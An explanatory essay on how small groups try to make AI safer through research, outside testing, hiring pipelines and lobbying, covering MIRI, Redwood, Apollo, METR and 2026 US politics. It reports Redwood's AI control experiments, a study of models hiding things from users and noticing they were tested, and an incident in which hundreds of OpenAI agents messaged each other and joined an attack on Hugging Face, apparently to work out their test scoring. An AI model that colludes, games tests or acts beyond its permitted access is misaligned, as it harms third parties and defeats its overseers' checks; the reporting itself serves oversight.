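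In October, Amodei had given examples of the US government listening to scientists or taking risks seriously. He said that Obama had given the geneticist George Church $100 million after Church wrote to him, though he then admitted that it had taken more than one letter. He also said that NASA takes asteroids and space debris seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky replied that some dangers are much easier to understand than others. From easiest to hardest, he listed asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI, and he thought that governments could understand the first three.

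Szilard's story also gives Karnofsky some support. Karnofsky had proposed persuading fellow scientists, and Szilard won over Enrico Fermi, a reluctant physicist, before anyone wrote to the president. But the letter to the president helped start the project that built the bomb, so a warning about a powerful technology can also make people want it.

Yudkowsky's other precedent was the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare the world for molecular machines. Yudkowsky said much of his strategy came from the lesson that "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work". One explanation for the failure is that researchers began competing for government nanotechnology funding, and discrediting Drexler's ideas was an easy way to get ahead.

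Amodei thought Foresight was wrong about at least part of the science. He cited the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer must give off when it erases information, as a reason to worry less about tiny, extremely fast computers. Yudkowsky said that Foresight had an answer in reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, but Amodei had looked at Foresight's ideas and found them unconvincing. If Amodei was right, academics may have rejected some of Foresight's claims on their merits, and Foresight's experience would be weak evidence of how academics would receive a better argument.

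Yudkowsky also doubted that a whole field could learn to build Friendly AI in time. He said he would be much keener on Karnofsky's plan if he could see how everyone might learn to build one without someone learning to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until they were ready. Molecular biologists did this in 1974, when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, though they had far less money at stake than AI companies have now.

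Hallquist wanted to reach the organisations most likely to build AI. In a comment under *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, he wrote that if it was important for people at Google and the Defense Department to care about safety, building a movement might achieve more per dollar than technical research. He wasn't sure of this and still valued the research.

One reader there asked why MIRI didn't simply tell China, the NSA and Goldman Sachs that a carelessly built AI would kill them too. The reply was that "we've been trying", with discouraging results so far. Another commenter suggested that this may be because such organisations believe they can build an AI that predicts share prices, or runs a kebab van, and never cares about anything else. A warning won't persuade them unless it shows why that belief is wrong, which takes technical work. Persuasion and research therefore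 depend on each other more than the 2013 argument implied.

### Research that anyone can use

A small group can publish a safety method without anyone's permission and hope that a company's researchers read it, find that it works on their own systems and use it. Muehlhauser also thought that technical results earned attention that essays did not. He wrote that the mathematicians John Baez and Timothy Gowers were discussing MIRI's first mathematical result online within hours of its publication.

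Attracting mathematicians' attention was still far from making a product safer. Much of MIRI's early work dealt with the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in showing how an AI could trust a successor that reasons in the same way. Yudkowsky said at the meeting that he didn't consider it a major obstacle to AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Today's language models don't depend on the results of that work.

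Redwood Research's work on AI control came much closer to what the companies were building. Redwood argued that a developer that can't tell whether its model is trustworthy can still use it if a weaker, trusted model and a few people check its work closely enough to catch sabotage. In December 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues tested several such arrangements, with GPT-4 as the untrusted model and the older GPT-3.5 as the trusted one, both of which any customer could rent from OpenAI.

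Four researchers working for six months would have cost about $800,000, at $400,000 a year each. With that, Redwood helped start a line of research at much richer organisations. Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for AGI safety includes safeguards meant to work even if a model is misaligned, and the British government's AI Security Institute has a team working on control.

Once a method is published, the companies decide how to use it. They can adopt the easy parts and ignore the rest, and Redwood can't see inside their systems to check. A control method may also make a company confident enough to use a model it would otherwise have kept switched off. Whether that reduces risk depends on how good the checks are, and an outside researcher who publishes a method has no say in that.

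### Tests and investigations by outsiders

Outsiders can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not discuss. The company gives them access to a model or to records of what it did, and they run tests or read the records and report what they find. The company may then fix the problem, and if the report is public, customers and regulators can ask whether it has.

Apollo Research, a group founded in London in 2023, tests whether AI systems deceive the people using them. In September 2025 it published a joint study with OpenAI on covert behaviour, such as a model hiding something relevant from its user. OpenAI trained versions of two models to read and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before they acted. Apollo then helped test them in a wide range of situations. The training cut the rate of covert actions about thirtyfold but did not eliminate them. The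 models also recognised more often that someone was testing them, which may explain part of the improvement.

Neither organisation published what the study cost. Ten people working for half a year would have cost about $2 million at the same rate as before. For that, Apollo got to study how OpenAI trains a model to behave, and to read reasoning that OpenAI hides from ordinary users. No budget a small group could raise would have bought this access elsewhere. But OpenAI did the training, owned the models and decided whether to use the method in its products.

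The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was less comfortable for OpenAI. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and both published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how their test would be scored.

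OpenAI controlled whom it invited and held the records the two nonprofits needed. The nonprofits contributed at most several weeks of staff time, since the reports came out less than six weeks after OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. They got a detailed look at the most serious incident of its kind and could tell the public about it. OpenAI's own staff could have written an equally accurate report, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe it.

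### People who take jobs inside

A small organisation can train safety researchers whom a large developer then hires. At the company, they work on models that outsiders can't see. Later they may lead a team, or be present when managers decide whether to release a model.

Christiano's career shows how this worked before there were formal programmes. Muehlhauser recalled that Christiano, a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, first became interested in the subject through a puzzle about cryptographic boxes for AI. Carl Shulman then spent more than 200 hours, a few weeks of working time, talking with him, and Christiano became, in Muehlhauser's view, one of the most useful strategists in the field. Several years later he was leading alignment research at OpenAI.

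MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has done something similar on a much larger scale since late 2021. It pairs each scholar with an experienced mentor for about ten weeks, and many of the mentors work at the large developers. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its earlier programmes. Of those who answered, about 49% had jobs or internships in alignment, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on making AI more capable. Many alumni did not answer, and those who had left the field probably had less reason to.

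MATS spends tens of thousands of dollars on each scholar's stipend, housing, office space and computing for ten weeks. If a place costs $40,000 and one scholar in five joins a large developer's safety team, MATS would spend $200,000 per hire, enough to employ one researcher at a nonprofit for half a year. Once the developer hires the scholar, it pays her salary and computing bills, so a small group gets far more research for its money than it could by employing her itself, but it gives up any control over what she works on.

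How much another person inside a company adds depends on how many are already there. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes Greenblatt's scenarios for how hard the world might try to deal with the danger. In his "Plan D", which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people in each company are trying to deal with it. If so, one more adds a tenth to that company's effort. Glass.ai counts many more people at Anthropic, but its count includes safety jobs of every kind.

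Companies now matter more as employers than they did when Karnofsky made his proposal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety work has shifted from universities to the companies and to nonprofits that can move faster. A group that focused only on professors today would miss many of the people who make the decisions.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Small groups have also gone directly to the people in charge, expecting that a leader who understands the danger will hire safety staff, pay for research and slow down when it matters. The best-known attempt was in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old and co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, invited AI researchers from universities and companies to meet people who worried about superintelligence. Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind attended.

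The organisers kept the press away and sought agreement on a modest open letter, which called for research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people eventually signed it, including DeepMind's founders. Within days, Musk promised $10 million for such research. Almost 300 teams applied, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them, mostly at universities. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million, so Karnofsky was helping to fund what he had urged on MIRI less than two years before.

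With a conference and some months of organising, a new nonprofit had raised more money for safety research than MIRI had received in several years. MIRI may have benefited as well. Soares, who took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, wrote as So8res that he had many opportunities Muehlhauser had not had a year earlier. He expected "more engagement with the academic mainstream" under his leadership, though he thought Muehlhauser would probably have moved in that direction too.

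The companies gave up very little, because signing the letter committed nobody to delay a product, publish less or let outsiders in. Musk also drew a conclusion the organisers had not planned, and before the end of the year he had helped to found OpenAI. He eventually gave it several times as much as he had given to the institute's grants. Persuading a powerful person that AI could decide the future also gives that person a reason to want to build it.

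Writing can also persuade people. Transformer notes that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter story, with leading them into the field. He doubted that academics would listen, but a good number of students did, and some of them went on to work at the companies he was warning about.

### Leaders or ordinary staff

People who try to influence the companies disagree about whom to approach. Some think like salespeople. Someone selling software to a hospital finds out who chooses the software and talks to that person. In the same way, a small group should first decide what it wants a company to do, such as keeping a new training method secret, and then find the few people who can do it. They may not have the most senior titles. Working this out can also show the group that it was asking for the wrong thing.

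Others would rather talk to a large part of the staff, because nobody outside the company knows which decisions will matter in three years or who will make them. An engineer who runs tests during training might be the first to see that a model is becoming dangerously capable, and she could stop the run and take her results to the leadership. She is more likely to do this if she has already thought about what such a result would mean. When a company has only a few hundred employees, a group can talk to most of them, and their opinions soon reach the leadership.

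OpenAI was small when it released ChatGPT, but Anthropic now has thousands of employees. In an organisation of that size, people respond to what earns them a promotion, whatever they privately believe. If passing a safety test lets a team release its product, the team will learn to pass the test. It is easier to check whether a company has complied with a request not to publish a particular result, because everyone can see whether it was published.

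But leaders are harder to persuade. They are on their guard because many people want something from them, and they answer to investors and boards. Friendships with ordinary researchers take longer to have an effect, but they can change what a future manager cares about. One manager who understands why alignment is hard may be worth more than several who agree to delay a publication for six months.

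Either approach can backfire. A visitor who knows little about machine learning may confirm an engineer's suspicion that people who worry about AI don't know what they are talking about. This is especially likely when people turn to outreach because they have failed at research. A group with five capable researchers and a specific request should probably start with the people who can grant it. A group that trains newcomers, as MATS does, has already chosen the bottom-up approach.

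### Credibility, dependence and absorption

Critics say that safety work makes a company look safe, and that this appearance may matter more than the work itself. A large developer can grow only while customers, investors, governments and its own staff accept what it does. If a respected nonprofit tests its models and good young researchers keep joining its safety team, outsiders may relax and let the company build larger systems than they otherwise would. If those systems are only slightly safer, the help has done harm. Tobacco companies paid for research for decades partly because it made them look responsible.

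Defenders answer that this objection implies companies should spend less on safety, a claim they say needs strong evidence. They also doubt that investors or legislators can tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one. If those groups can't, keeping good people away would barely hurt a company's reputation but would deprive it of their work. Careful testing can also make a company look worse, as METR's account of hundreds of agents joining an attack presumably did.

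The criticism is strongest when the company decides what the public hears. A company can count less on good publicity from a group that can publish unfavourable findings than from one that advises it in private. The group can also state what it didn't test. But the company can still mention the collaboration in a press release and leave out the caveats.

A second worry is that evaluators who need access will be careful not to lose it. Without lying, they may ask for less, soften a sentence or postpone a report until after a product launch. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't know what it would have written without that condition.

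Evaluators can limit their dependence on developers by refusing payment. METR takes no money from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. But donors' wealth may depend on the same companies. In September 2026 Stan argued that independent scrutiny of the leading developers was becoming a "derivative" of their valuations, because the next wave of philanthropy depended on their share prices. Redwood's grant comes from Coefficient Giving, whose older fortune comes largely from Facebook, so its funding still depends only loosely on those share prices. It will depend on them more if Anthropic's shareholders become the main donors.

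An evaluator that works with several developers has less to lose by upsetting one of them. It can also test models that anyone can pay to use, as Redwood did in 2023. Neither approach helps when the evidence is in a company's internal records. The evaluator then has to stay on good terms with the company unless it has a legal right of access or a binding promise, such as those companies have begun to make about embedded evaluators.

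The third objection is that people who join a large developer to make it safer may stop trying, or may be given other work. A new hire may arrive with firm views about what the company should refuse to do. She then makes friends, earns shares and regularly hears why the competitors are worse. After some years she may agree with her employer or have stopped raising the subject. Even if she doesn't change her mind, managers can move her to a project that helps sell the product. Three people argued to Yudkowsky in 2013 for winning over AI researchers, and two of them, Karnofsky and Amodei, ended up at a company racing to build advanced AI.

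People who support taking such jobs reply that a company is likely to respond better to a warning sign if its researchers eat lunch with colleagues who fear a catastrophe. They add that someone else would otherwise take the job, and might care less. An employee who becomes disillusioned can leave and say why, and her account will carry more weight because she worked there.

That last reply assumes that people do leave. Shares that staff can't sell for months give them a reason to wait, and confidentiality agreements can limit what they say afterwards. A training programme could find out how serious the problem is by asking its alumni every year what they work on and whether they have ever stopped or changed anything. MATS's survey answered the first question for 2024. A donor would learn much more about what another hire is worth from answers to the second.

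## The case for persuading governments and the public

A researcher at Anthropic may persuade her managers to hold back a dangerous model, but she can't make OpenAI or Google hold back theirs, and her managers know it. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. For this reason, some people argue that a small group should spend its scarce money on persuading governments and voters, who can bind every company at once, including companies not yet founded.

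The case for persuading governments holds whether or not the companies want to stop, and persuading one company isn't enough in either case. If each company would rather continue whatever the others do, only an outside authority can stop them. If each would stop provided the rest did too, it still needs assurance that the others won't cheat, which a law with inspectors can provide.

### MIRI's change of course

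In 2013 Yudkowsky doubted that a president would act on a letter like Einstein's. Ten years later, his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made persuading governments its main work. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced the change in January 2024. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious users. Communications would support that aim, and research would probably get a lower priority than policy or communications.

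MIRI turned to persuading governments and the public partly because it had lost hope in technical research. It had started a new engineering programme in 2017, but by late 2020 Soares judged that the programme had largely failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more capable than some staff had expected. When MIRI polled its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI.

The other reason was that outsiders had listened. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that autumn. Chuck Schumer, then the majority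 leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

Bourgon still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but considered every other plan he knew of worse. A colleague disagreed in the announcement and expected more from research on safety standards and from influencing decision makers at the companies than from new regulation in the next one to three years. So far the colleague has been right about Congress, which nearly three years later had passed no law limiting the development of frontier AI.

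MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy in May, under the heading "Shut it Down". Legislators normally trade concessions, so MIRI expected most AI bills to be "ground down into ineffective compromises". It thought legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they came to believe that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

MIRI chose to be blunt, although several people had advised more diplomacy. It said many other groups already made the diplomatic case, often with staff who privately agreed with MIRI. It also thought that audiences recognise political manoeuvring and have grown numb to it, and that a softened message could never produce the drastic action it wanted. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it.

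Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, then their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public. It left protests to others. It also decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst capabilities it would be too late. As a less drastic request, it asked governments and companies to set up an "off-switch", meaning the rules, monitoring and procedures they would need to halt dangerous development quickly if they decided to.

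### The book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. People who agree on little else endorsed the book, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, geneticist George Church, a retired three-star general, actor Whoopi Goldberg and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

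Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that Yudkowsky had formed his conclusions before modern AI existed and hadn't revised them. She argued that today's models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human values along with human knowledge. A MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on one kind of AI. He thought systems that developers train without understanding them deserve even less confidence than systems designed piece by piece. This dispute affects the choice of strategy because a worldwide halt would require such large sacrifices that it is justified only if the danger is close to what the book describes. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might prefer that AI development continue under strict rules.

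MIRI said that millions of people watched interviews with the book's authors and that its conversations with policymakers became more productive. It also said that it was too early to judge the book's effect, and that December it was still looking for someone to measure which of its arguments worked. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI estimates the total cost of its work from 2024 to 2026, including research and operations, at about $21 million.

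### What voters say, and how much they care

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The share who said it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

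People who want AI to slow down may not want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Yet in a radio interview, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar, a Democrat, cited a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% supported an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence and about 25% opposed one.

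These answers are compatible, since a person can want to ban a machine nobody could control and still want AI to help find new medicines. They are awkward for MIRI, which thinks that ordinary work on the most advanced models leads to superintelligence and that governments must stop that work as well as superintelligence itself.

Agreeing with a pollster also doesn't commit voters to anything. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But when he ranked 39 issues by importance to voters, AI came 22nd, about level with crime, as thezvi reports. A senator who ignores the 64% loses few votes if most of those voters choose candidates based on prices or health care.

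### What the incidents did

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a widely shared post that AI could kill everyone. Shor found that AI's importance to voters then rose as much in one week as it had in the whole previous year. That year included most of the book's time on sale and the July attack on Hugging Face, so much of the sudden rise probably came from the resignation and the news around it.

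Public support for caution predates these events. According to Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'* (2026), Gallup reported in September 2025 that 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. The book came out that month, so it can't have had much effect on the figure, and the 2026 incidents had not yet happened.

The book's influence is easier to see in individual legislators. According to thezvi, reading it convinced Casar of the danger of extinction. The AI bill he introduced in the summer of 2026 was still about jobs, and would have taxed the industry to pay for new ones. His campaign to ban superintelligence became public in mid-September, days after Coxon's resignation. That news seems to have given him an opportunity to act on what he had read.

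Soares had a similar experience. He told New York magazine that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that month he went to Washington to meet one representative and about six came through the room, asking how much time they had and what they should do. His earlier work hadn't produced such a meeting, but when legislators became alarmed, they knew whom to ask and he had a proposal ready.

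Representative Casar's plan resembles MIRI's. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he was preparing with Senator Bernie Sanders. The act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Meanwhile, the United States would seek a verifiable treaty with China. MIRI's halt would last longer, because setting up a regulator would not show that anyone could control a superintelligence.

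Other small groups were ready as well. On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held a one-day assembly in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Bannon and the head of the country's largest union federation among the scheduled speakers. An event like that takes more than a week to organise, so the institute must have begun before Coxon resigned. Soon afterwards, the heads of METR and Apollo Research testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. One enthusiastic viewer, whose account thezvi reprints, thought most of the senators understood the attack on Hugging Face well. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves.

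The companies have also done much of the persuading. In his re-election victory speech in November, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology billionaires for building bunkers while they warned that their own products might cause human extinction.

### How small groups helped to pass a law in California

California's Senate Bill 53 shows what small groups can achieve in a legislature. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored SB 1047. In California, sponsors help write a bill, find witnesses and lobby for it. The three were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group that a high-school student founded in 2020; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy.

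California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and keep the ability to shut it down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended that companies disclose more about their safety work and report incidents.

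Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and the economic group were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, another small nonprofit. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Large developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in half an hour.

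The small groups helped draft the legislation, provided witnesses and kept working after the veto. They weren't solely responsible for the law, because Wiener chose to carry both bills and Newsom's academics gave him a version he could sign. The outcome was also much as MIRI had predicted in May 2024. A bill that could have kept a dangerous model from release became one that requires companies to publish documents, most of which the leading developers were already publishing voluntarily.

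Supporters can reply that modest laws influence lawmakers elsewhere. Before New York's AI safety law took effect, the governor brought it closer to California's. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed a federal version of the strongest state laws. This influence began with a few organisations that worked on a bill that failed, and no small group could have paid for so much of it in advance.

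### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending is a much more expensive way to influence legislators. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, and Public First wanted stricter ones. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

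| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Amodei and other supporters of AI safety | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| Primary of Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

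Before the election, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported a narrower total of $48 million in spending by safety groups and individual donors by mid-October, including money from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. The two totals overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice.

The industry's network won a larger share of its races partly because it picked easier ones. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records for both networks and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Safe incumbents who didn't need the money may not support their donors' policies in return. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

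The network's biggest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

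Safety donors can take only limited credit for this. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in a good year for their party, and that anger over data centres helped them. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. A voter who fears that a data centre will raise her electricity bill may support the same candidate as MIRI without sharing any of its beliefs, and she might be satisfied if the data centre were built elsewhere.

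Spending a lot on an election can achieve little. Public First spent $15 million on the Bores primary, enough to fund nearly five years of MIRI's planned outreach, and Bores lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million and won, but the victory hurt it too. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected, so the win may have cost the network three times what it spent in lost funding.

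Smaller sums were sometimes more effective. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, spent a little over $1 million against a California Democrat and a Montana Republican, and $300,000 for the Democrat's challenger. Both candidates it opposed lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But two races in an unusual year are weak evidence, and MIRI couldn't do the same, because American charities of its type may not support or oppose candidates.

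Public First's most useful result may be two new members of the House whom it backed, Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Both have experience getting AI laws through a legislature, and Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law.

### Claims of a bought and partisan campaign

Opponents, including David Sacks in 2025, say that rich donors manufactured the alarm about AI. Trump called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" in September 2026, and Curi reports that Trump's allies had begun a new campaign against Anthropic and the safety advocates close to it. The charge about donors is easier to believe when the founder of an AI company helps fund candidates who would regulate his rivals.

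Gallup found its 80% before Public First existed, which is good evidence against the claim that election money created public concern. thezvi disputes the related claim that talk of extinction is marketing, pointing out that the companies, Anthropic especially, discourage their current staff from discussing extinction in public. A company using fear to sell its product would presumably encourage them to discuss it.

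A more serious danger is that AI safety could become a partisan cause. Casar and Sanders lead the campaign for a ban, and the elections gave Democrats a reason to treat AI as their issue. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, they will have a reason to oppose it whatever the evidence. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so safety advocates need Republican support.

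AI safety advocates haven't lost Republicans' support yet. More than half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. On AI, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Josh Hawley, a very conservative senator from Missouri, questioned witnesses at the hearing on rogue agents. A small group can help keep the issue from becoming partisan by working with people like him, even when most of its allies are Democrats.

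### Too few groups, and the case for a modest deal

In *The Flood* (July 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that Washington had too few AI safety groups to make good use of the money about to come from AI companies' employees. Donors would have to overfund the few established organisations or give nothing. Overfunding them would attract attention, provoke opponents and concentrate the money on a single political strategy.

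Leicht's example was the bill from Trahan and Obernolte. It offered a federal version of the strongest state laws and more money and authority for the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development, which companies had long wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, rejected the exchange and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht objected that the advertisements omitted the bill's safety provisions and linked the override to murders and school shootings. He feared that other politicians would learn not to propose compromises.

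The group was betting that a better deal would come later. It also depended on allies such as unions and child-safety campaigners, who would never trade away state laws for rules about catastrophic risk. Leicht conceded that the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway. Since the elections, waiting looks like a better bet than it did in July, because a more sympathetic Congress will write the next draft. But waiting also has a downside, because dangerous systems could arrive before the better deal does.

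People who favour modest rules think governments learn to regulate through practice. An agency that tests models and collects incident reports this year will be better placed to order a halt if it ever needs one. MIRI accepts part of this reasoning in its off-switch proposal, but objects that a weak law can let legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. That is possible, but California took more interest in AI safety after passing its first law on it, and its attorney general has served a subpoena on OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

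Donors would need to fund different organisations for the two approaches, because a group that negotiates over a bill can't also tell everyone that their children will die even if it passes. MIRI made this point in 2024 when it left coalition-building to others. Its bluntness may make a modest law look reasonable by comparison or make the subject look eccentric, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

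### The White House

On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His term runs until January 2029. Until then, passing a law over his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, a higher bar than the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end a filibuster.

A worldwide halt would require voters to care, Congress to act, the president to agree and China to join. If each step had an even chance and didn't depend on the others, the plan would succeed about 6% of the time. But the steps are connected, because an accident serious enough to alarm voters would also alarm presidents. Supporters of outreach can also accept poor odds, as Bourgon did, if they think the other plans are less likely to work.

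Congress can investigate AI companies without the president's approval. Birenbaum (2026), in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*, reports that Casar will again lead the House's Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries. Casar wants the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, and Senator Ed Markey has promised to send the companies many subpoenas. A committee can demand records that METR and Redwood could see only with OpenAI's permission, and it can ask those nonprofits to explain them.

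### Rivals abroad

Legislators most often object by pointing to China. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, scoffed at the idea that China would hold back because America did. Casar answers that nobody can win a race that ends at a cliff, and that the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear agreements despite their rivalry. He adds that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so a pause in the United States would slow both countries.

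His last point is partly right. Chinese companies would lose a source of training material, but they could make progress on their own. If they are still as far behind as Amodei judged DeepSeek to be, an American pause would give diplomats about a year, perhaps a little more, before Chinese models passed the American ones.

The nuclear comparison has limits as well. The Soviet Union and the United States kept thousands of warheads under their agreements, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to forgo something neither has and each fears the other might get. China might want such a ban for its own reasons. One senator at the hearing on rogue agents thought its government was so intent on control that it would never let AI systems run loose, but another thought it cared too little about human life to stop.

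MIRI wants the United States to stop together with other countries. Its governance researchers have drafted an international agreement and study how countries could check that others were obeying it. They concentrate on computing power because training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which inspectors could count. But as training methods improve, developers need fewer chips. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could match today's best model after three years with a twenty-seventh of the chips. A lasting halt would therefore have to lower its computing limits every year or restrict research into better methods, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

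## Whether outside work changes what the companies build

International agreements take years to negotiate, and until one exists the companies will decide how to build their systems. A small group that tries to influence those decisions assumes that people can make an AI system safe after somebody else has designed it to be capable, and that the company will accept advice that slows its work or costs it money. If either assumption is wrong, outside research and persuasion achieve little, and the case for building a separate system from scratch becomes stronger.

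### Whether a safe design has to come first

At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky argued that a safe design had to come first. According to the transcript from Open Philanthropy, he said that someone who began with a Friendly design could still fill in many of its parts freely. But someone who had assembled a powerful AI from whatever worked probably couldn't add a Friendly design to it afterwards, though they might reuse some of the pieces. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, saying that engineers who need guarantees about a program's behaviour structure it very differently from engineers who just want it to work with as little effort as possible.

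Amodei asked how much of the system this applied to. If Google built a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex within 10 or 20 years, he asked, would Yudkowsky put it into a Friendly AI? Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was much more nervous about components that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI's own code, where a single mistake could permanently change the AI's goals.

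Steinhardt had more faith in statistical testing. Yudkowsky answered that 10,000 successful trials show only how an AI behaves in circumstances like those of the trials, and that a superintelligence would have options that testers had been unable to give it. Steinhardt thought this argument was too broad, because the world changes all the time, and an AI that failed whenever something changed would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

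Yudkowsky also thought that an AI would correct its false beliefs but not its wrong goals. If it expected objects to fall upwards, it would soon see that they don't, but nothing it observed would show that its goals were slightly wrong. Amodei suspected that many dangerous AIs would first fail in ways that made them useless, so safety and usefulness would tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI could work without being safe.

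They also disagreed about transparency. According to MIRI, Steinhardt and Amodei thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that answers questions. Yudkowsky expected that state to be opaque at first and only partly understandable later. So far he has been closer to the truth. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that AI developers did not understand how their own creations worked.

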